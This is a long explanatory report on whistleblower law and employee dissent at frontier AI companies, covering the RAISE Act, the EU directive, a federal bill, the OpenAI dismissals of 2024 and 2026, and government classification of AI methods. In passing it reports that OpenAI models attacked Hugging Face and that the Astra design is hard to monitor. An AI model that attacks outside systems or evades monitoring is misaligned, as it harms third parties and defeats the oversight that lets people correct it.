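New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Cooley's summary, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), says that the amendments removed a section protecting employees and contractors who report safety concerns. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* also says the protections were removed, but by an earlier amendment.

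New York's general whistleblower law is broader than California's. It protects people who reasonably believe that an employer's practice poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The practice need not break the law or threaten a minimum number of deaths, and LawAI notes that the law covers significant harm to even one person. It also covers individual contractors, whom frontier AI companies often hire to test models.

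The researcher would therefore have a simpler case if she worked in her company's New York office than in San Francisco, where her case would fall under a law written for frontier AI. She would not have to show that she was a covered employee, or connect the design to 50 casualties. She would normally have to make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before going to a public body, and she has already done so. She would have trouble satisfying the word "specific", because she can describe what the company has lost but not what the model will do.

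### Europe's rules

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the EU AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects contractors, suppliers' staff, former workers and job applicants, as well as a whistleblower's colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation because of the report. An employer that punishes someone after a report has to prove that it had another reason.

The directive covers breaches of EU law, not danger in general, but it defines breaches to include acts that defeat the purpose of a rule. Reports may also concern breaches that very probably will happen. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which include losing control of a model. If the researcher reasonably believed that her company had skipped that assessment for the new design, she could report a breach to the European Commission's AI Office,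 which opened a channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. Her case would be much weaker if the company had done a careful assessment and reached a conclusion she disliked.

Unlike the American laws, the directive also protects some disclosures to the public. A person may go public if they have reported to the authorities and seen no appropriate action within three months (six in some cases), or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. The protection could cover an interview with a journalist.

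These rights are of little practical use to an employee in San Francisco. She can report to the AI Office, but if her company dismisses her, she will probably bring her case under California law. The rules are more useful to staff in Dublin or Paris. The directive does not apply in London, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, but British law protects reports of danger to anyone's health or safety and, under strict conditions, disclosures to the press.

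### The federal bill

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would apply nationwide. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it on 15 May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. A broader draft law, the Great American AI Act, also includes whistleblower protections. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that efforts to pass binding AI safeguards stalled in Congress that month, when Republican senators blocked attempts to speed up two AI safety bills.

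The bill would protect people who report any violation of federal law connected with AI, or "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. LawAI explains that the second part fills a significant gap by protecting people who cannot point to a broken law. The researcher would not have to belong to a safety team or estimate how many people the danger could kill or injure, and she could report it to any member of Congress.

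Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) argue in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the words "failure to appropriately respond" make a whistleblower prove both that a danger exists and that the company handled it badly. The law for federal employees, which has used "substantial and specific danger" for decades, does not require proof that the danger was handled badly. A company could cite almost any response, however superficial, as a defence. OpenAI, for example, could cite the 27 pages on monitorability in its system card for Astra.

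The bill partly addresses this problem by protecting information about conduct that a person "reasonably believes" to be a violation. The researcher might therefore keep her protection even if she lost the argument about whether the company's response was adequate. But few people will want to be the first to risk their career on an undefined phrase. Removing that phrase, as Gitau and colleagues suggest, would do little to weaken the bill.

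The bill also protects reports of security lapses that could let someone steal leading AI technology. Under it, the five people who told Reuters about OpenAI's weak internal security would have been fully protected in taking the same complaint to a congressional committee, but not in telling Reuters.

Under the bill, someone who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor, and could seek a jury trial in federal court if the department did not decide within 180 days. A successful claimant would get their job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. The procedure comes from a law for airline workers, and Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* places the bill in a long line of industry-specific laws that began with nuclear energy in 1978.

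Double back pay can still leave an AI researcher worse off, because so much of her income is equity. Suppose she earns $300,000 a year in salary and $700,000 in shares, and wins her case two years after her dismissal:

Double back pay on salary alone: 2 × 2 × $300,000 = $1.2 million

Pay she would have received: 2 × ($300,000 + $700,000) = $2 million

She is $800,000 short before interest and any further compensation. If the court counted the shares as pay, she would receive $4 million. Gitau and colleagues say that courts have not settled how to treat unvested equity, and they want the bill to mention it explicitly and to protect immigration status. Many AI researchers hold work visas tied to their employer, and on the most common one, a dismissed worker usually has only 60 days to find another sponsor or leave the country.

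The bill also doesn't deal properly with the kind of contract OpenAI used in 2024. It prevents contracts from waiving an employee's rights and bars agreements that force disputes into private arbitration. But unlike the SEC's rule, it does not forbid a company to put intimidating language in a contract. A clause that no court would enforce can still silence an employee who doesn't know that or can't afford to find out.

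### Internal reporting channels

OpenAI introduced an anonymous "Integrity Line" in March 2024, two months before the dispute over exit agreements. In July, the company told senators that its handbook prohibited retaliation and allowed employees to make disclosures to "any national, federal, state, or local government agency". It published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024.

The handbook might help the researcher more than SB 53 does, because OpenAI's description of it to the senators mentioned no restriction to catastrophic risk or to a special class of employee. But a company can rewrite its handbook, and a court may not treat one as a binding promise. Warren and Trahan asked which document would prevail if the handbook conflicted with an employment agreement. They also asked how many reports the Integrity Line had received, how many had reached the board, and whether the company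 had disciplined anyone who used it.

Anthropic built its reporting channel around its Responsible Scaling Policy. The October 2024 version promised staff a way to report possible breaches anonymously to the officer in charge of the policy, with a route to the board if the complaint concerned that officer. It also promised that non-disparagement clauses would not stop anyone from raising safety concerns publicly or revealing that a clause existed. This second promise would have prevented much of what happened at OpenAI, though it does not permit anyone to disclose confidential information. The channel would not suit the researcher's complaint well, because she does not claim that her company has broken its policy.

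Google has a general helpline that accepts anonymous reports, and its code of conduct forbids retaliation against people who report violations of the code, company policy or the law. These rules cover the whole company, including complaints about harassment and expenses, and would be an awkward fit for a concern about a model that cannot be monitored. xAI's risk framework of August 2025 says only that employees may raise imminent threats to public safety with government agencies.

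SB 53 now requires large developers to let covered employees report catastrophic risks anonymously, to update the person who reported each month on the investigation, and to share reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those a report accuses. An employee can use this channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief, which is a stricter test. LawAI observes that an employee could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and punished her.

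A company might well work out who sent an anonymous report, and SB 53 doesn't forbid it to try. Only a few people may know enough about an unreleased design to write the report. Software that can trace a newspaper article to the handful of people who read the internal documents behind it could presumably do the same with an anonymous complaint. A channel run by an outside firm that passes on the substance of a complaint but not its wording would offer better protection, though a very specific complaint would still point to its author.

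### Journalists and independent evaluators

American whistleblower laws mostly protect reports to governments and to managers. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three researchers over information that reportedly went to an outside safety organisation. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who knew of no law that protects such disclosures and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He added that this did not settle whether OpenAI was right to dismiss the researchers, which he could not judge without knowing what they had shared.

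Caution is reasonable because a government agency has legal duties and can often act on what it learns, whereas anyone can call themselves a safety evaluator, and some evaluators also work for the company's competitors. But agencies may lack the expertise to understand a warning that an organisation like METR would understand immediately. LawAI also points out that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene where nobody has broken the law. If the researcher sent her report there, it might be entirely protected but achieve nothing.

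A law could protect what employees tell evaluators the company has already let in, as long as it concerns the subject the evaluators are there to examine. The secret would be fairly safe, because the company would have chosen the evaluators and signed a confidentiality agreement with them. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects these disclosures, so employees have to rely on whatever permission the company gives them, and they can lose their jobs in a dispute about its limits.

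The evaluators' staff have little protection either. They may discover that a developer has published only its better test results, but because they work for the evaluator, often under a partnership for which the developer pays nothing, the federal bill does not count them as the developer's employees or contractors. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone to whom a developer has given access to a non-public system under a written agreement. They cite Sarbanes-Oxley as a warning about narrow definitions. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under that act, many because the person worked for a subsidiary of a listed company. Congress later amended the law to include subsidiaries.

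Public investigations give employees a somewhat safer way to speak. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI in the week of the dismissals, and the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. California's general law protects employees who give information to a public body conducting an investigation if they have reasonable cause to believe the information reveals a violation.

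Employees still take the greatest risk when they disclose information to journalists. The US Constitution limits governments' power to punish speech, but it does not stop a private company from dismissing someone for talking to a reporter. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even when danger is imminent. Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to protect it where other reports have failed or would be futile, or where the danger is serious and imminent, much as EU law does. Without that protection, the researcher can warn the public about designs like this one but can't reveal that her company is using one.

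## Employee dissent, dismissals and the chilling effect

Employees of AI companies can dissent without leaking, whether in a meeting, a petition or a public resignation, and they can often warn the public without revealing any secrets. But the employees who object most strongly to a company's safety decisions are often the ones who know the relevant secrets. When a company dismisses one of them and cites a leak, outsiders find it hard to tell whether the company was enforcing a rule or punishing a critic.

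### Dissent that needs no secrets

Objecting in private carries the least risk, but executives can easily ignore it. The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees told executives the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests, months before OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, repeated this account in a letter to OpenAI and complained that the company had not mentioned the warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar in August (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*).

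Companies find petitions harder to ignore. When OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned, and Altman returned within days. At Google, about 4,000 employees signed a 2018 petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, and the company decided not to renew the contract. In both cases, the main threat was that the signatories might leave.

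More recently, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter that Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote after OpenAI dismissed them. They credit Jasmine Wang with coining "pacing", a word OpenAI used in August 2026 to describe holding back work on its models until security improved. The signatories were just under 9% of the roughly 4,500 people who worked at OpenAI in March. That figure is a poor estimate of how many employees shared the view, because those who didn't sign may have disagreed, been too busy or feared for their jobs. But a petition shows that more than a few people share a concern without revealing what any of them knows, and a company can't dismiss 394 employees as easily as one.

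Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned publicly from Anthropic in September 2026. He warned that the leading companies were "gaming with our lives" by racing to build ever more powerful models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). The warning did not depend on secrets, since the competition between the companies is public knowledge. Coxon's experience made it more credible, and his resignation showed that he was willing to give up his job over it.

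Three OpenAI employees criticised the company while still working there. Mikita Balesni wrote on X on 10 September that he worked at OpenAI and thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. The next day his colleague Tomek Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" but very happy that he was allowed to say so. Wang responded to Coxon's resignation by writing about the danger of speeding towards AI that improves itself. OpenAI dismissed all three about three weeks later.

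Outsiders cannot check general warnings like these. A reader who hears that an insider puts the chance of extinction above 10% learns what the insider believes but not why. If the reason is a failed test, the insider may have to break a confidentiality agreement to explain it.

### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI, and the other two at Google DeepMind. They argued that insiders were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but that confidentiality agreements let them take their concerns only to the companies that might be at fault. Ordinary whistleblower laws, they added, did little to help people worried about dangers that were still legal. They asked companies to promise four things:

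1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested pay.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to take concerns to its board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let these people raise concerns with the public too, as long as they protect trade secrets.
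4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The first promise addressed the exit agreements that OpenAI had abandoned a few weeks earlier. The last, which was the most controversial, would leave employees free to go public until their company had an adequate anonymous process for raising concerns. The signatories accepted that employees should use such a process first if it existed, and that they should not release confidential information unnecessarily.

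Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, replied on X that the letter was a serious error. He agreed that whistleblowers needed some protection, but argued that disclosing confidential information from a frontier AI company could itself be dangerous, even with good intentions. In his view, the signatories were asking for safety staff to be free to disclose whatever they personally judged necessary. He predicted that safety staff would lose their colleagues' trust under such a policy. Product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings for fear that they would publicise what they heard, leaving them with less influence on the decisions they cared about.

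Achiam's point about danger is strong for some secrets. An employee who published a training method to prove it was unsafe would also help every competitor use it, and nobody could retract it. His point is weaker for a failed test, which an employee can usually describe without explaining how to build the model. His point about trust applies more widely, because even a harmless disclosure could make product managers more cautious about what they say in front of safety staff.

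The disagreement depends largely on what it means for other processes to have "failed", which the letter does not define. If a process fails whenever the board rejects an employee's argument, Achiam is right that employees would be deciding for themselves. If it fails only when nobody investigates or replies, employees would have much less freedom to disclose. The EU's whistleblower directive avoids much of this difficulty by giving the authorities a deadline, although someone still has to decide whether the authorities have acted appropriately.

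### Telling enforcement from retaliation

A company retaliates when it punishes someone for raising a concern or making a protected disclosure, whereas it enforces a rule when it punishes a violation that it would punish in anyone. A dismissal can involve both if the employee broke a rule but would have received only a warning had they never complained. To judge whether a dismissal was retaliatory, one therefore has to ask how the company would have treated someone who did the same thing but had no history of dissent.

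Labour arbitrators have long had to answer similar questions. In 1966 Carroll Daugherty set out seven tests of whether an employer had just cause to discipline a worker, including advance warning, a fair investigation and equal treatment. Unionised workplaces still use versions of them. Most AI employees have no right to such a hearing, but outsiders can ask much the same things about their dismissals:

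- Was the rule clear before the employee acted?
- Does the company apply it to people who do not dissent?
- When did the company learn of the violation, and how soon after the dissent did it act?
- Did it give the employee its reasons in writing?
- Could the employee reply before the company decided?

Equal treatment is the most informative test and the hardest for outsiders to apply. Suppose 40 employees have broken a rule against discussing work with outside researchers in private chats, and ten of the 40 are known critics of the company. The company dismisses three people, all of them critics. If it had picked the three at random, the chance of that would be:

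(10 ÷ 40) × (9 ÷ 39) × (8 ÷ 38) ≈ 1.2%

This would be suspicious, though the critics might have shared more sensitive material than the others. Now suppose that the company had discovered only five of the 40 violations, four of them by critics:

(4 ÷ 5) × (3 ÷ 4) × (2 ÷ 3) = 40%

The choice of whom to dismiss now looks quite ordinary, but the reason the investigators found so many critics is still unclear. They may have had good grounds to focus on critics, such as a leaked document that mostly critics had read, or they may have searched only the people who annoyed executives. A company can treat everyone it catches equally and still retaliate through its choice of whom to investigate.

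Timing is easier to establish but is often weak evidence. If an employee criticises the company every week, any dismissal will come within a week of a criticism. Timing is stronger evidence when the company has known about a violation for months and acts on it only after the employee complains.

Written reasons for a dismissal matter because they are hard to change later. American courts often treat shifting explanations as a sign that the stated reason is a pretext. Lawyers may therefore advise a company to write down as little as possible. The absence of a written explanation does not prove a bad motive, but it makes it harder for an employee to point out a mistake.

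### Leopold Aschenbrenner

OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024. Silicon UK's *OpenAI fires researchers*, citing The Information, reports that after an internal investigation the company accused both men of leaking, but that it was not clear what they had leaked. Aschenbrenner had worked on the Superalignment team, which studied how people might control AI systems more capable than themselves.

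He gave his side two months later, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that in 2023 he wrote a memo warning that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign states from stealing its model weights and key algorithmic secrets. He showed it to colleagues and some executives. After a serious security incident a few weeks later, he sent it to members of the board, and human resources gave him a warning for doing so. Investigators later went through his files and messages, and a lawyer asked him whether the government should be involved in developing advanced AI and whether his team was loyal to the company.

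According to Aschenbrenner, the alleged leak was a brainstorming document about future safety and security measures, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comments. He said he had first removed a reference to a planned computing cluster, and that sharing such drafts was normal at OpenAI. When he asked what was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) by 2027 or 2028. He also said OpenAI had told him it was dismissing him, rather than warning him again, because of the security memo.

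The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarised these claims in *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn* and noted that OpenAI had not responded after more than a week. In July, an OpenAI spokeswoman, Liz Bourgeois, told The New York Times that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised had not led to his departure. She said OpenAI disagreed with many of his claims about its work, including his description of a security incident that the company said it had dealt with and reported to the board before he joined.

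Bourgeois meant the early 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's staff forum. If Aschenbrenner meant the same intrusion, he got the order of events wrong, because he said it happened after he wrote his memo as an employee. If he meant a different one, her reply did not answer him. A dated list of the incidents reported to the board would clarify which one he meant.

OpenAI's 2023 policy on sharing drafts, and other drafts that employees sent out at the time, would help show how clear the rule was. Aschenbrenner's explanation would be much more convincing if dozens of people had shared similar documents without trouble. The most useful date would be when OpenAI learned that he had shared the document. If it knew before the memo reached the board and did nothing, the leak looks like an excuse to dismiss him. If it found out only during the later investigation, the delay has an innocent explanation, though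 the reason for the investigation would still matter.

Izmailov's dismissal complicates the comparison because he isn't publicly known to have written a security memo. If he had shared similar material, OpenAI may simply have been enforcing a rule, but the company has not described his conduct either. OpenAI could also have dismissed Aschenbrenner for his part in an internal power struggle, whatever it thought of his memo or the alleged leak. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* describes him as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had taken part in the attempt to remove Altman. Aschenbrenner had also declined to sign the employees' letter demanding that the board resign.

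He had some chance to reply, because he was interviewed before the dismissal. The best evidence would be a record of the meeting at which OpenAI dismissed him. If it contains the remark about the memo, the company's denial is wrong, at least about the severity of the penalty.

### The October 2026 dismissals

OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni on 1 October after an inquiry that reportedly began with The Information's September article about its model Astra. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), summarising a Wall Street Journal account, says that at meetings in September, security staff wanted each of the three to unlock their own phone and show them chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. The security staff found that the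 chats with him used disappearing messages, which the app deletes after a set time.

OpenAI said that day that the dismissed employees had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". On 9 October, after they had published their letter, it said it had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what they had disclosed. It added, "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns," according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). OpenAI also told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). The company did not specify the violations or link the dismissals to the employees' communication with the evaluator METR.

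Korbak and colleagues addressed their letter to three groups that oversee or advise on safety at OpenAI. They deny leaking the Astra story and say they had no motive to, because the story undermined their efforts to get AI companies to agree on limits for models that nobody can monitor. According to Constantin, they also say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. They say OpenAI gave each of them a different reason.

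| Person | Reason the researcher reports | Reply | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | He was the technical contact for METR and tried to follow policies that were still changing | Dated instructions about METR; the messages he sent |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, asked IT to remove it, and reported an accidental click within minutes | Her requests to IT; email logs; her message to the executive |
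| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | Board members and executives knew of the work, and he removed sensitive details | The documents before and after editing; his managers' replies |

Wang's account should be the easiest to check. If she asked IT to remove her access before she opened the email, there should be a record of the request. The logs should also show whether she opened one sensitive message or many. Neither side has published these records. Even if the records support her account, OpenAI may have had other complaints about her that it did not explain.

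OpenAI maintains that its policies were clear, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), but the researchers say that the Hugging Face investigation was without precedent and that "internal policies were being developed in real time". Both could be partly right if OpenAI had a clear general rule on confidentiality but no specific rule about what METR could see. The researchers also appeal repeatedly to the company's "norms". Employees may routinely do something with their managers' knowledge even though a written policy forbids it, and the company can then enforce the policy without warning.

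The chats with Greenblatt raise the same difficulty. Nolan reports that OpenAI had given METR and Redwood Research access for six days after the Hugging Face attack. An employee might therefore reasonably have considered Redwood's staff authorised contacts, but permission to discuss the attack would not automatically have covered the design of Astra. Astra's design may not have been the main issue, either. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which could mean its computer systems rather than its models.

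Disappearing messages look suspicious to an investigator, but people also use them to protect private conversations if a phone is lost or stolen. Deleting the messages also removes evidence that might have cleared the sender. If nobody kept them, the best remaining evidence would be any files the researchers sent, Greenblatt's account, and whatever security staff saw or copied in September.

OpenAI had an innocent reason to question at least one of these three first. Korbak had helped to find out why models like Astra were harder to monitor, so he knew much of what the article was about. The company could strengthen its case that it treated employees equally by showing that it also questioned others with the same knowledge, including people who had never criticised it, and asked to see their phones. Casar and his colleagues ask whether OpenAI has dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns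 or talking to safety groups. It would be at least as useful to know what happened to employees who shared similar material but had no such concerns.

OpenAI clearly tolerated some dissent, since it did not punish all 394 people who signed the petition for slower development. But a few well-known dismissals might be enough to intimidate hundreds of critics.

The timing is ambiguous too. The researchers' posts of 10 and 11 September came about three weeks before their dismissal, but The Information's article had appeared on 1 September. If security staff were already investigating the researchers by 10 September, the posts can't have caused the inquiry, although they could still have influenced its outcome. Knowing when OpenAI opened the inquiry and first asked for the researchers' phones would resolve this.

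OpenAI's conduct looks worse on written reasons. Korbak says the company gave him its reason verbally, not in writing. By his account, the head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and a guard then took his badge and walked him out. OpenAI may have kept its public statements vague to protect the employees' privacy and avoid repeating the sensitive information, but neither aim would prevent it from giving each person a written explanation in private.

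The researchers had some chance to reply in the September meetings, but perhaps not to every accusation. Their letter mentions a rumour that they had shared a memo meant for the board. They believe the rumour rests on a mistaken assumption, and say OpenAI never raised it with them. If the memo influenced the decision, OpenAI decided without hearing their answer. The company could end the rumour by saying that the memo played no part, if that is true.

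Casar's group sent its letter on 29 October and asked OpenAI to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November, including what the researchers shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. The group also wants Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. OpenAI already says it does not dismiss people for raising concerns, so such a promise would not settle the central dispute unless it specified which information employees may share and with whom.

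### Whether employees feel able to speak

A dismissal can have a chilling effect even if it was justified. Colleagues who know only that someone "mishandled sensitive information" can't tell which actions to avoid, so they may avoid everything that person was known for, including lawful criticism and approved work with outsiders. Korbak and colleagues make this argument, writing that everyone at OpenAI is "left guessing where the line is". They ask the company to set out how employees may work with external safety organisations, which would reduce the problem whether or not the dismissals were fair.

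The researchers say their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. They worked closely with those colleagues and may well have heard this directly, but they also have an interest in showing that OpenAI treated its former researchers badly. Wang went further in a post on X, telling those still at the company that if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups, "you could be next, without being told why." Her warning is a prediction, and it may itself make some employees more fearful.

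There is better evidence that many people at OpenAI felt free to speak before October. Korbak praised that freedom on 11 September, before he had a dismissal to contest. So many OpenAI and Anthropic employees posted their fears about AI that month that people on X speculated about why. Even in their letter, the researchers say the company encouraged open disagreement until the week they left.

The signatures on the Right to Warn letter suggest that staff were less bold in June 2024. Five of the thirteen signatories still worked at a frontier AI company. The four at OpenAI signed anonymously, and only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave his name. He said he had no particular warning to give about his employer, so he may have had less to fear. Four people are a small sample, but they signed only weeks after the public learned that OpenAI's terms let it threaten former employees' equity. If staff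 became bolder over the next two years, OpenAI's decision to drop those terms may have helped.

Research on other workplaces suggests that silence is common even without a prominent dismissal. In interviews that Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin published in 2003, 85% of 40 employees from various companies said they had at some point felt unable to raise an important issue with their bosses. In a survey published in 2021, the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American nonprofit, found that 79% of US employees who had reported misconduct said they then suffered retaliation, up from 44% in 2017. Some of them may have mistaken an ordinary setback for punishment. Most people in both studies had far less money at stake than an AI researcher with unsold shares, but they may also have found it harder to get another job.

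Surveys of AI employees have to overcome the fear that they are trying to measure. A worker who is afraid to criticise the company may also be afraid to admit it in a questionnaire, particularly if the employer sends it out. A method that grew out of a 1965 proposal by the statistician Stanley Warner gives respondents some protection. Each person secretly tosses a coin. If it lands heads, they answer "yes" whatever the truth. If it lands tails, they say honestly whether fear of punishment has stopped them from raising a safety concern. Nobody can tell what a particular "yes" means, but the total is still informative. If 65% of 400 employees answered "yes":

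Estimated share who stayed silent out of fear: (65% − 50%) ÷ 50% = 30%

The coin flip adds a lot of uncertainty. With 400 respondents, the estimate could easily be wrong by 9 percentage points in either direction, and with a safety team of 40, by about 30 points. The method therefore works for a whole company but reveals little about a small safety team, whose silence might matter most.

Counting what people do avoids some of these problems. Researchers could compare how often OpenAI's safety staff publicly criticised the company before and after 1 October, and OpenAI could do the same with reports to its internal hotline and contacts with outside evaluators. They would need a comparison group, because Coxon's resignation and the Hugging Face attack had made September an unusually busy month for public criticism, which would probably have declined anyway. If it fell by 40% among OpenAI's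 staff and by 30% among Anthropic's, most of the decline at OpenAI would probably have had causes other than the dismissals. The comparison could still understate the effect, because employees at Anthropic and Google also read about the dismissals and may have become more cautious.

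## What classification means and whether it could reach a private AI company

In the disputes described so far, the company decided what was secret. If the government classified the work, officials would decide, and the company could not overrule them. Classified information is information that a government has formally restricted on national security grounds. US officials classify it as Confidential if disclosure could damage national security, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. Disclosure carries legal penalties, most of which come from the Espionage Act and related criminal laws.

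A company with a classified training method would need the government's permission to publish it, teach it to a new engineer or show it to an outside evaluator such as METR. A trade secret is much less restrictive for its owner, who may publish it or show it to anyone, while the law punishes people who steal it. Export controls limit which foreigners may receive a technology but normally let a company share it with Americans. A company that voluntarily withholds a method can decide to publish it at any time.

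If an AI company's engineers devise a method with investors' money, on the company's own computers and without government help, no existing law lets an official simply declare it classified. But several laws could restrict the method or bring it under government control.

| Legal route | Could it cover the method? | What would have to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13526 | Not while it is purely private | The government acquires or controls it |
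| Atomic Energy Act | Only if it contains nuclear data | Nothing; such data is secret from its creation |
| Patent secrecy order | Yes | The company applies for a patent |
| Government contract | Yes, if the work falls under the contract | The company signs |
| Export controls | Yes, but mainly against foreigners | The Commerce Department requires a licence |
| New statute | Probably, within constitutional limits | Congress passes it |

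### The executive order on classification

Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama signed in December 2009, is the main set of rules on classification. It sets four conditions for classifying information. The information must be owned by the government, produced by or for it, or under its control. It must also fall into a category listed in the order. An official with the authority to classify must make the decision, and must determine that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security.

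A powerful training method could meet the first three conditions fairly easily, since the listed categories include scientific and technological matters related to national security. The obstacle is the condition about ownership and control. The order defines "control" as the authority of the agency that originated the information to regulate access to it, which is narrower than the government's general power to regulate private activities. No agency originated the engineers' method, so on a natural reading officials could not gain control of it just by telling the company to keep quiet.

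The government's security manual for contractors supports this reading. Under it, the government can classify information that a contractor develops outside a classified contract only if the information incorporates classified information the contractor had already seen, or if the government first acquires a proprietary interest in it. The government could therefore buy the method and then classify it. If the company refused to sell, officials would need a law that let them take it, and would probably have to pay compensation.

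The order also forbids officials to classify information to hide a violation of law, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. Officials could not lawfully classify a failed safety test just because it embarrassed an agency or its supplier. These limits are hard to enforce from outside because critics can't easily challenge the classification of a document they haven't seen. Congress passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act in 2010 out of concern about excessive secrecy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*.

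### Nuclear data and the Progressive case

The Atomic Energy Act restricts nuclear information regardless of who owns it. Its category of Restricted Data covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of those materials to generate energy, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is restricted as soon as someone thinks of it, without any decision by an official.

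In 2001, the Department of Energy decided that parts of SILEX, a laser process for enriching uranium that a private Australian company had invented, were Restricted Data. This is the closest precedent for classifying a company's own method, but the decision depended entirely on the process being nuclear, and an ordinary method for training language models contains no nuclear data.

The act could still cover what a model produces. If a model under test worked out a practical warhead design from published physics, both the design and the company's record of the answer would be Restricted Data under the government's reading. The company's safety finding would then be classified even if the company had never signed a government contract.

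The best-known test of the act came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had worked out the basic design of the hydrogen bomb from public sources and interviews, and *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to publish his article. The magazine sent a draft to the Department of Energy, which asked a federal court to block publication. In March, Judge Robert Warren issued an injunction. He acknowledged the constitutional presumption against stopping publication in advance, but thought that wrongly allowing the article to be published could contribute to nuclear war.

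In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, containing much of the same information. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue. No appeal court decided whether the injunction was lawful. The case shows that a judge may stop a private author from publishing for months when a statute specifically covers the subject and the feared harm is extreme. An AI company could argue that no such statute exists for training methods.

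### Patents and the cryptographers

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 allows the government to restrict purely private inventions. Patent officials show sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the patent office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. The order lasts up to a year, but the office can renew it repeatedly. An inventor who breaks it can go to prison for up to two years, and one who obeys can claim compensation. Roughly 6,000 such orders have been in force in recent years, though many cover inventions that the government paid for.

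An order could therefore cover the company's training method, but only if the company applied for a patent. A patent normally requires the inventor to publish a description of the invention, so a company that wants to hide a method from competitors has good reason not to apply.

In 1978 the government used these secrecy orders against two inventions in cryptography, the study of codes and how to break them. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had applied to patent a cipher device. Carl Nicolai and three partners had used their own money to design a cheap voice scrambler. The law allowed the orders, but the inventors complained to the press, and the government withdrew both within months amid bad publicity.

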